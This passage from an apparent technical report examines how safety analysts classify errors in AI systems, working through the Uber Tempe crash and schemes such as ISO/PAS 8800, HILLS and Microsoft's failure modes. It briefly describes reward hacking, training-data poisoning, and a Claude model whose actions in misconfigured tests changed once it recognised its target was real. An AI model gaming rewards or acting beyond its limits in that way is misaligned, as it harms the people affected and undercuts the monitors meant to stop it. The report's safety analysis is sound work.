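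After that second, the software would brake up to its limits only if doing so would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact. If an obstacle stayed where it was, a collision that the software could not avoid within its limits at the start would be even harder to avoid a second later. The software would therefore brake hard only if the situation had improved during the delay.

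Uber also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's and the brakes had no rule for prioritizing conflicting commands. Uber and Volvo solved both problems after the crash.

Finally, Uber relied on one operator per car. Until autumn 2017, a second person sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events on a laptop. To run more cars, Uber then gave that task to the operator behind the wheel. The operator had to watch the road and the software, keep her hands near the wheel, and occasionally look away to record events on a tablet.

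### Probable cause and legal outcome

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. The phone was streaming a television show, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put it. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but its records showed no activity at that time.

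The NTSB listed these contributing factors:

- Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks
- its ineffective oversight of operators
- its lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully because it rarely fails
- the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs
- the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated-vehicle testing

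The NTSB attributed the first three contributing factors to Uber's inadequate safety culture. It did not include the wrong labels and predictions in its statement of probable cause, but it found separately that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from these limitations.

Comparing the operator with her colleagues, as with the nurse who dismissed an alert, is only partly possible. Uber knew about phone use before the crash, because between April 2017 and February 2018 it found 18 operators breaking its phone rules, of whom it retrained nine and dismissed nine. How common phone use was is unclear from these numbers, since supervisors rarely checked the videos, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Still, the operator's distraction on this trip was unusually clear. On her previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road.

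The NTSB does not assign blame or legal liability. In 2020, a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the court sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### Classifying each output and decision

| Output or decision | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting an object from 5.6 seconds | Correct | Something was there, and the software continued to track it |
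| "Vehicle" | Wrong | She was on foot, and the label gave her a vehicle's goal |
| "Other" and "bicycle" | Disputed | The answer depends on the reference |
| "Static" and "along the left lane" | Wrong, and reached the car's behaviour | She was walking across the road, but the car did not slow for her |
| Plan to steer right at 1.5 seconds | Reasonable for a static object, wrong for her | She was walking in the same direction |
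| Recognising an emergency at 1.2 seconds | Correct but late | The car was about to hit her |
| Suppressing the braking | As specified, but hazardous | It held back a response to a real danger |
| Alert and gradual slowdown at 0.2 seconds | As specified, but too late | The operator and the car had almost no time to respond |
| Disabling the Volvo system | Hazardous only in combination | The car needed it only if the software and operator both missed someone |
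| Relying on one operator | Hazardous only in combination | Her distraction mattered because the software did not stop |

The software recognized the emergency partly by luck. It predicted that a bicycle would travel along the car's lane, when the woman was actually walking across it, but either movement would have put her in front of the car.

Action suppression was meant to mask false alarms, but here it masked a correct alarm. An engineer who counted only the suppressed false alarms would have considered it a success.

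The record does not show a later stage of the software correcting a wrong output in time, but human operators may have masked earlier errors. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber trained them for such encounters. If they took over in these cases, they would have prevented collisions but left the software's weakness in place. By the time of the crash, Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

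The category "correct output, wrong context" does not fit the crash well when applied to the whole car. Uber permitted testing at night and on city roads at up to 45 mph (72 km/h), so the car was within its operational design domain. A one-day count after the crash recorded 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists on this stretch of road, although a nearby musical event probably raised the numbers. People crossing the road were an ordinary part of that domain, and the software did not account for them well enough.

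ISO 21448 did not exist in 2018, but its categories can be applied in hindsight. The system reported no sensor or system failures, and its braking rules operated as designed. The unstable labels were a performance insufficiency, while the rules on tracking history, pedestrian goals and braking were insufficiencies of specification. The operator's phone use would be indirect misuse.

### Points on which analysts could differ

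Careful analysts could disagree about whether the label "other" was an error. *NTSB Report implies serious fault for Uber in fatality*, a blog post about the investigators' preliminary report, notes that software commonly classifies an object as unknown when it first detects it at a distance. On that view, "other" was a reasonable way to express uncertainty, and the mistake was the rule that treated unknown objects as static. An analyst who compares the label with the available classes would call it wrong, because the victim was a pedestrian and the software had a class for pedestrians.

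Whether the label "other" was a component failure depends partly on how far the car was from the pedestrian. When lidar first produced the label, the car was about 100 metres away, and a requirement could reasonably allow the software more time to classify her. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the car was only about 28 metres away, and the software had been tracking her for four seconds. By then, "other" was a component failure under any requirement strict enough to be useful on a city street.

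The label "bicycle" raises the same problem as the man at the red light. It was wrong under the one-foot-on-the-ground rule, but someone who wanted to know only what objects were present could accept it, because there was a bicycle. The dispute matters less than it seems, because the software's prediction that she would follow the lane was wrong either way.

It is also unclear why the software never classified her as a pedestrian. In one passage, the NTSB attributes this to her crossing away from a crosswalk, which the design did not consider. In its analysis, the NTSB says that the software could identify pedestrians but would not give them the goal of crossing there, and that identifying objects is difficult for any such system. The first explanation suggests a missing rule and the second a weak classifier, and developers would need to know which was right before they could fix the labels.

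Under Smith and colleagues' scheme, the wrong path predictions were hazardous outputs with error, but they could be classed as either expected or unexpected. Uber's operator training covered pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, so the company as a whole expected them. The investigation does not establish whether its developers had seen the software relabel someone pushing a bicycle.

The blog post describes the main problem as a failure of perception, while IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* calls the loss of tracking history worse than the treatment of unknown objects as static. The focus on tracking history is more useful to an engineer, because learned classifiers will sometimes reclassify an unusual object, but the rest of the software can be designed to keep the object's past positions when that happens.

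### Which single change would have prevented the collision

The evidence is strongest that an attentive operator could have avoided the crash. The NTSB found that nothing blocked the operator's view of the pedestrian from the moment the software detected the pedestrian. In a test four days later, a police officer driving the same car at night saw a colleague in dark clothing from 194 metres away. He was driving at only 8 km/h and knew what to look for, so this distance is an optimistic estimate. Drivers also tend not to look outside their lane in a curve, and the car came out of a curve only 3.9 seconds before the impact.

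The NTSB estimated that, allowing for the curve, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start responding. It put the latest moment for full braking at about two seconds before impact. That estimate seems cautious because it allows for the whole 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop. With the braking force that police measured at the site, the car could have stopped in only about 21 metres, a distance it would have covered in 1.1 seconds at its original speed. The finding that the operator could probably have avoided or softened the collision is therefore well supported.

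There is also good evidence for leaving the Volvo system on. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, and in 17 of them automatic braking slowed the car enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 16 km/h. But Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally, and it specified the system's pedestrian function only up to 69 km/h, slightly below the car's speed when the software recognised the emergency. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove the same model towards a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. The NTSB concluded only that the system might have prevented or at least mitigated the crash.

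The effect of keeping the tracking history is less certain. Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which kept an object's history after a change of class. It correctly classified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. But as the NTSB notes, this version also allowed for crossings away from crosswalks and no longer suppressed braking, so the result does not show which change was necessary.

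By a rough calculation, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 72 km/h within Uber's braking limits, so it had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before the impact. By then, lidar had been detecting the woman for three seconds, and a straight line through her positions would probably have led into the car's lane. The software could therefore have stopped the car in time without labelling her correctly, if it had kept her past positions and given her actual movement more weight than the goal of following a lane.

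Adding a goal for crossing away from a crosswalk would probably not have been enough by itself, because the software would have given that goal only to someone it classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified the victim as one. It might have been enough if the missing goal was also the reason for that failure.

Removing action suppression alone would not have prevented the collision either. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began, and the system limited how quickly braking could increase, so the car would still have hit her at about 50 to 56 km/h, compared with the actual 63. After the crash, Uber also raised that limit from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed. With both changes, the car would have hit her at about 36 km/h, which would have given her a better chance of survival.

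Nobody tested what a second operator would have done. The NTSB considers that person another chance to spot a hazard and a reminder to the driver of her responsibilities. The reminder may have been more important, because the second operator's own task involved looking at a laptop. The driver probably would not have streamed a television show for the whole trip with a colleague beside her, but that is an inference about behaviour that simulating the car cannot confirm.

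## How assurance guidance documents classify output errors

In the last seconds before the Tempe crash, Uber's software labelled a pedestrian "other". An analyst could classify that error by its cause (a weak classifier or a missing rule), its form (a wrong class), its effect on the car (a plan to steer around her instead of braking), or what Uber's developers knew about the weakness beforehand. Guidance documents differ in which of these they use. The hazard contribution modes of 2020 group errors first by effect and then by what the developers expected. ISO 21448 classifies insufficiencies by cause and scenarios by what is known about them. Some other documents classify applications or development work instead of errors.

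### ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of AI elements in vehicles and extends ISO 21448 to cover their functional insufficiencies. It also covers functions outside ISO 21448's scope, such as an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance.

Clause 6.7 sorts errors mainly by cause and then by effect. Its three parts cover a cause-and-effect chain, classes of root cause, and a classification of errors by their safety impact. ISO's free preview shows only the headings of these parts, but *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) quotes the core of the chain. A triggering condition leads to an AI error, such as a missing box, which can propagate through the AI system. This closely resembles the chain in ISO 21448, except that here the triggering condition can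 activate a fault as well as a functional insufficiency. An analyst can therefore describe a broken connector and a weakness in low sun in the same terms.

Documents differ on whether a fault comes before or after an error. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* puts the fault first. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, in which an error can be a person's mistake and a fault is how an error appears in software. A team that copies entries between documents could therefore record a programmer's mistake where a wrong output belongs.

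Slides by Jama Software (2025), which sells tools for managing requirements, trace the root causes of an AI model's functional insufficiencies to its data, such as a poor strategy for collecting images, or to its design, such as a poor choice of model parameters. This is a vendor's summary, but it matches the specification's separate clauses on data and design.

The preview does not name the classes of safety impact. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) reproduces a requirement to reduce the risk from "contributing AI errors", which suggests that ISO separates errors that contribute to a safety risk from those that do not.

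ISO leaves hazard analysis to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle. If those engineers never consider old lane markings, the developers of the lane-keeping component may have no requirement that classifies accurately reading an old marking as an error. Experience on the road can fill such gaps. As Abbaspour and colleagues summarise the method, developers also derive safety requirements from insufficiencies they find in operation.

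The 2024 edition is still current, but ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026 and lists two preliminary revision projects as abandoned. According to DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, work on a companion technical report began on 2 June 2026.

### A stop-sign detector under ISO/PAS 8800

Hawkins, of the University of York, applies the specification to a component that detects stop signs. He considers only errors that come from functional insufficiencies, and leaves hardware failures and faults in the computer that runs the model to other analyses. He then sorts the wrong outputs by form, because the component can miss a sign, add one that does not exist or put one in the wrong place. Each form has its own requirement:

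- Missed: the component must detect a stop sign on the car's planned path in 95% of frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- Added: where there is no sign, the component must avoid reporting one in more than 99% of frames. This is the likeliest reading of an ambiguously worded requirement.
- Misplaced: the reported position must be within 1.2 metres of the true one.

These limits are adequate only if the rest of the car can tolerate the errors they allow. At 20 frames a second, a false detection in 1% of frames means one every five seconds on average, so the decision software has to require several detections before it stops the car. The 95% limit also does not restrict how the misses are spread. A component could meet it while missing the same one sign in 20 in every frame and detecting the others every time. Hawkins starts from a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles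 and expects the system's architect to decide how many detections each sign needs. Tests against the 95% limit would therefore have to count missed signs as well as missed frames.

The developers next replace the three requirements with a single one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score measures position by the overlap between boxes, so they must show how the overlap relates to the limit of 1.2 metres. Two components with the same score could also differ in how often they miss signs and how often they report signs that aren't there. Hawkins returns to this distinction when the developers choose among their trained models, since they have to weigh how each type of error would affect the car.

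The example also includes a data-related cause. The developers have about 52,000 images from German roads, but too few show heavy rain, so they add synthetic ones. They find this gap by checking the data against a list of weather conditions before anyone has seen the component fail, which is easier than finding the cause of an error that has already happened.

### Tracing an error back to its cause

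Priyadershi and colleagues at Nvidia tested several ways of explaining a driving model's errors. They degraded 1,996 recorded driving clips in seven ways, including fog, rain, motion blur and changes in brightness. They therefore knew the true cause of each disturbance and could check whether an explanation was correct about it.

SHAP, a widely used method that ranks a model's inputs by their influence on the result, put the actual disturbance among its top five features in 52.9% of cases where the driving model failed without any warning sign. The researchers also fitted a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which others. The graph consistently linked three of the seven disturbances to changes in the car's planned path but never included the other four, although a simple comparison of degraded and original clips found effects for all seven. A program that had to identify the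 disturbance from later signals alone was right about 30% of the time, no better than always guessing the most common disturbance.

The results come from one driving model, and other methods might do better. Still, the results suggest that classifying errors by cause is most reliable in tests, where engineers control the conditions. After a crash, engineers may have only the outputs. Even the detailed record of the Tempe crash did not establish the root cause of the wrong labels.

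### Schemes that sort applications or development work

*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) is a technical report that applies across industries. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safeguards around equipment that AI controls, and AI that helps engineers develop safety functions.

The report classifies an application by its usage level, which depends on the AI's task, and its technology class, which depends on how far existing standards can be used to show that the technology is safe. For Class I, existing standards are enough. A pedestrian detector has the same level and class whether it misses people or detects people who aren't there, so the scheme helps to set the amount of assurance but does not distinguish types of error. ISO adapted parts of the report for PAS 8800, but not the levels and classes. ISO and IEC have begun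 a technical specification, TS 22440, to follow the report.

AMLAS, the University of York's 2021 guidance on assuring machine learning, divides developers' work into stages. Priyadershi and colleagues match the first five to scoping, safety requirements, data, model development and verification, and the sixth to operation and incidents. A failure to detect a pedestrian could reveal a weakness in any of these stages. The guidance helps a team see which claim in its safety case no longer holds, but it has no category for the failure itself.

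UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products (third edition, 2023), also centres on the safety case. It gives developers long lists of topics to consider, from sensor limits to the behaviour of people near the vehicle. An item can be a cause, an effect or a gap in the developers' knowledge, so the lists are reminders rather than mutually exclusive categories.

In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts applications by how a person and the AI share the work. In its 2024 concept paper, Level 1 applications assist a person, Level 2 applications work with one as a team, and Level 3 covers more advanced automation. The levels serve a similar purpose to the software control categories in MIL-STD-882E, but they describe how tasks are shared, not the safeguards against an accident. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE has been working on a process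 standard for developing such products. The data categories of Kaakai and colleagues, such as outliers and novelties, are part of the same line of work. They sort a component's inputs, so the analyst still has to work out which outputs could be hazardous.

### Microsoft's failure modes

Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019), in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, list 17 failure modes. Eleven are attacks, such as poisoning the training data. The other six are unintentional, and the paper defines these as cases in which a system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome":

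- Reward hacking: a reinforcement-learning system earns its reward in a way its designers did not want.
- Side effects: a robot gets its reward for moving a box, but knocks over a vase on the way.
- Distributional shifts: a program that has learned to avoid lava in a simulation fails when the researchers move the lava slightly.
- Natural adversarial examples: a system misrecognises an unaltered input that someone found by searching for hard cases.
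- Common corruption: fog, noise or a change in brightness makes an image recogniser less accurate.
- Incomplete testing: the developers never tested realistic conditions, such as a stop sign that the wind has knocked down.

The definition fits the robot and the vase well, because the robot did what it was rewarded for. It does not fit an image recogniser that gives a wrong answer in fog, since that output is incorrect as well as unsafe. Nor does it fit incomplete testing, which is not an output. Pai (2019) raised this last problem in *Failure Modes in ML*, pointing out that the list combined failure modes of components with steps in the development process that could cause them. He posted this to a mailing list for safety engineers in December 2019, two months before the workshop on the hazard contribution modes.

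The mixture matters less for the paper's purpose of giving developers, security staff, lawyers and policymakers a shared vocabulary. Microsoft used the list to change how its engineers identify threats before release. For hazard analysis, however, the mixture makes double counting likely. An analyst could correctly record one missed pedestrian in fog as both common corruption and incomplete testing.

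### HILLS

Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, separate components from development steps by analysing them at different levels. They adapted HAZOP, a method from the chemical industry in which a team applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "early" to each part of a system. Their version, HILLS, sorts errors by form at three levels, shown here with examples from an underwater vehicle that has to find a dock:

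- System level: the deviation is "no action" in the data flow from the camera to the classifier. The hazard is an erratic path, and one remedy is a second guidance system that uses sound.
- Development level: the deviation is "wrong label". Someone has mislabelled the training images, so the model's predictions are less accurate.
- Inside the model: the deviation is "imprecise extracting" of image features. The network may have too few layers, which leads to wrong outputs.

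Qi and colleagues call problems at the two lower levels latent hazards because such problems cannot damage anything directly. They also added guide words for machine learning, such as "incapable" for data that nobody can label and "perturbed" for data that an attacker has altered.

HILLS connects the levels by matching guide words. For example, "no localisation" at the development level may be related to "no action" at the system level. Qi and colleagues accept that this works only if the analysts happened to choose identical words. They also sketch a Bayesian network that links causes, threats and remedies by probability, but its numbers are only illustrative.

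HILLS inherits a more basic limit from HAZOP, which assumes that a problem arises only when something deviates from the intended design. An accurate reading of an old lane marking therefore counts as a deviation only if the analysts have specified that the intention is to measure the current lane.

### Six cases under five schemes

The table applies the five schemes that have categories for errors or their sources to six cases from earlier in the report. The documents do not classify these cases. "No category" means that none of the scheme's categories fits the case.

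| Case | Hazard contribution modes | ISO 21448 | ISO/PAS 8800 | Microsoft's failure modes | HILLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The detector misses a pedestrian and nothing corrects it | With error, expected or unexpected | Performance insufficiency, if the specification is adequate | AI error that reaches the car's behaviour | Common corruption or distributional shift, depending on the cause | "No" detection |
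| The tracker bridges a one-frame miss | No category | Multiple-point insufficiency, if another weakness could make it dangerous | AI error that goes no further | No category | "No" detection, with the tracker as a remedy |
| The component accurately measures an old lane marking | Expected and accurate | Insufficiency of specification, unless the specification excludes old markings | AI error only if a requirement excludes old markings | Fits the definition; the nearest mode is incomplete testing | No category, unless the intention is to find the current lane |
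| An accurate survival prediction leads doctors to withhold useful treatment | Accurate, expected or unexpected | No category (road vehicles only) | No category (road vehicles only) | Fits the definition but none of the six modes | No category |
| Two functions work correctly but conflict | Unexpected and accurate, for each component separately | Insufficiency of specification at vehicle level | No category | No category | "Invalid", if the functions exchange conflicting data |
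| An operator dismisses a correct alert | No category | Indirect misuse, if the operator is a driver | No category | No category | "No action" by the user |

All five schemes cover the uncorrected miss, although they describe it differently. Most gaps occur where the output is right or something other than the component determines the result. HILLS handles the last two cases better than its focus on deviations suggests. Its example treats the user as part of the system, and its guide word "invalid" covers data that conflict with another component. But the analysts have to define the system broadly enough. If they leave out the user, for example, their analysis will not cover the dismissed alert.

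Interpreting the categories in any of these schemes more broadly could fill the empty cells, but it would remove what makes a category useful. For example, HAZOP could in principle cover the survival prediction, because every accident is a deviation from the intention to be safe. But "deviation from safety" does not show whether the hospital should change the model, the rule for giving treatment or the way doctors use the prediction.

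The gaps under ISO/PAS 8800 are partly deliberate, because ISO expects vehicle engineers to find conflicts between functions before they set requirements for an AI component. A carmaker can therefore cover every road-vehicle case in the table by combining ISO/PAS 8800 with ISO 21448. These schemes include no equivalent pair for hospitals.

### Agreement between analysts

A classification can be used to compare incidents only if different analysts put the same case in the same category. The work described here offers little evidence that they do. Smith and colleagues illustrate their four modes with their own examples. Qi and colleagues call the choice of guide words "quite subjective" because experts may use different words for the same cause.

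Siva Kumar and colleagues revised their list after a usability study with teams across Microsoft and 23 outside partners. They often saw developers and lawyers interpret machine-learning failures as familiar software attacks, such as data theft. This is a useful warning about how people misread categories, but the paper gives no figures for agreement. Priyadershi and colleagues scored explanation methods against 19 criteria that they had themselves derived from standards. They have only outlined a check by two panels.

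A proper test would have to allow for agreement by chance. Suppose two analysts each sort 100 hazardous outputs into "expected" and "unexpected", each puts half in either category, and they agree on 70. They would have agreed on about 50 by guessing. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, is then

(0.70 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That would be too low for comparing two companies' incident records, even though 70% sounds respectable.

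*Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a taxonomy of AI incidents, includes a study of agreement between raters. The independent rater had written an earlier work that the paper cites, so the result may not apply to analysts who are new to the subject.

There is also no good evidence here that the schemes find more hazards. Qi and colleagues report that their lower levels revealed causes that an analysis of the whole vehicle would have missed. But they did not compare their results with a separate team's using ordinary HAZOP, so the extra causes could be due to the extra time or the analysts' expertise.

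### Language models and agents

Most of these schemes assume that a component has a well-defined output and a reference to compare it with. But a language model's answer can be partly right, and several answers may be acceptable. Recent work on language models classifies failures more by their causes and consequences.

*Evaluation Blindness* describes three failures that can all look like a wrong answer from the model but need different remedies. In the US court case *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed citations that ChatGPT had invented. The taxonomy treats this as a safety and compliance failure because the setting was high-stakes and nothing verified the citations. A system that retrieves outdated regulations from an old search index has an integration failure. Model drift occurs when a provider updates the underlying model and its answers quietly change.

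The outdated index closely resembles the old lane marking. If the model accurately summarises the regulation it receives, the user still gets the wrong rule, and a better model would not help. The "expected and accurate" mode fits this case well, provided the developers knew that the index could go out of date.

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) classifies the causes of failures separately from their forms, which avoids the problem Pai found in Microsoft's list. The researchers identified 178 failures in a system's reviews of 148 patients' medication. A clinician graded each failure from no harm to death, assuming that someone would follow the recommendation without further review. An error that a doctor would have caught is therefore still graded by the harm it could have done. Only one clinician graded each failure, so it is unknown whether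 others would have agreed.

*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes a scheme for hospitals that review AI failures. Each record has a trigger, a mechanism, a clinical pathway and a corrective action. Because the mechanism can lie in the hospital's workflow, the scheme can classify the two medical cases that were hard to place in the table. For the dismissed alert, the mechanism could be a long series of false alerts, and the pathway a delay in treatment. For the survival prediction, the mechanism could be the rule that links treatment to the model's output. The categories are provisional because reviewers first describe cases freely and then group recurring patterns.

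An agent's actions are harder to classify because it takes many of them in sequence and learns about its surroundings as it goes. In Anthropic's misconfigured tests, for example, the right category for Claude Opus 4.7's actions changed once the model recognised that its target was real. A single category for the whole run would hide the point at which a monitor should have intervened. An analyst can instead treat the agent as the controller in an STPA and classify each action in its context.

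In the imaginary car, a tracker separate from the detector can mask the detector's misses by bridging them. An agent, however, may use the same model to interpret a situation, choose an action and review the result, so the review can repeat the original mistake. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* describes a system that recommends an unsuitable drug because of "detection-action dissociation", which apparently means that the system recognised the interaction but did not act on it. The corrective action is a separate drug-interaction check and a review by a pharmacist, neither of which depends on the model to catch its own error.
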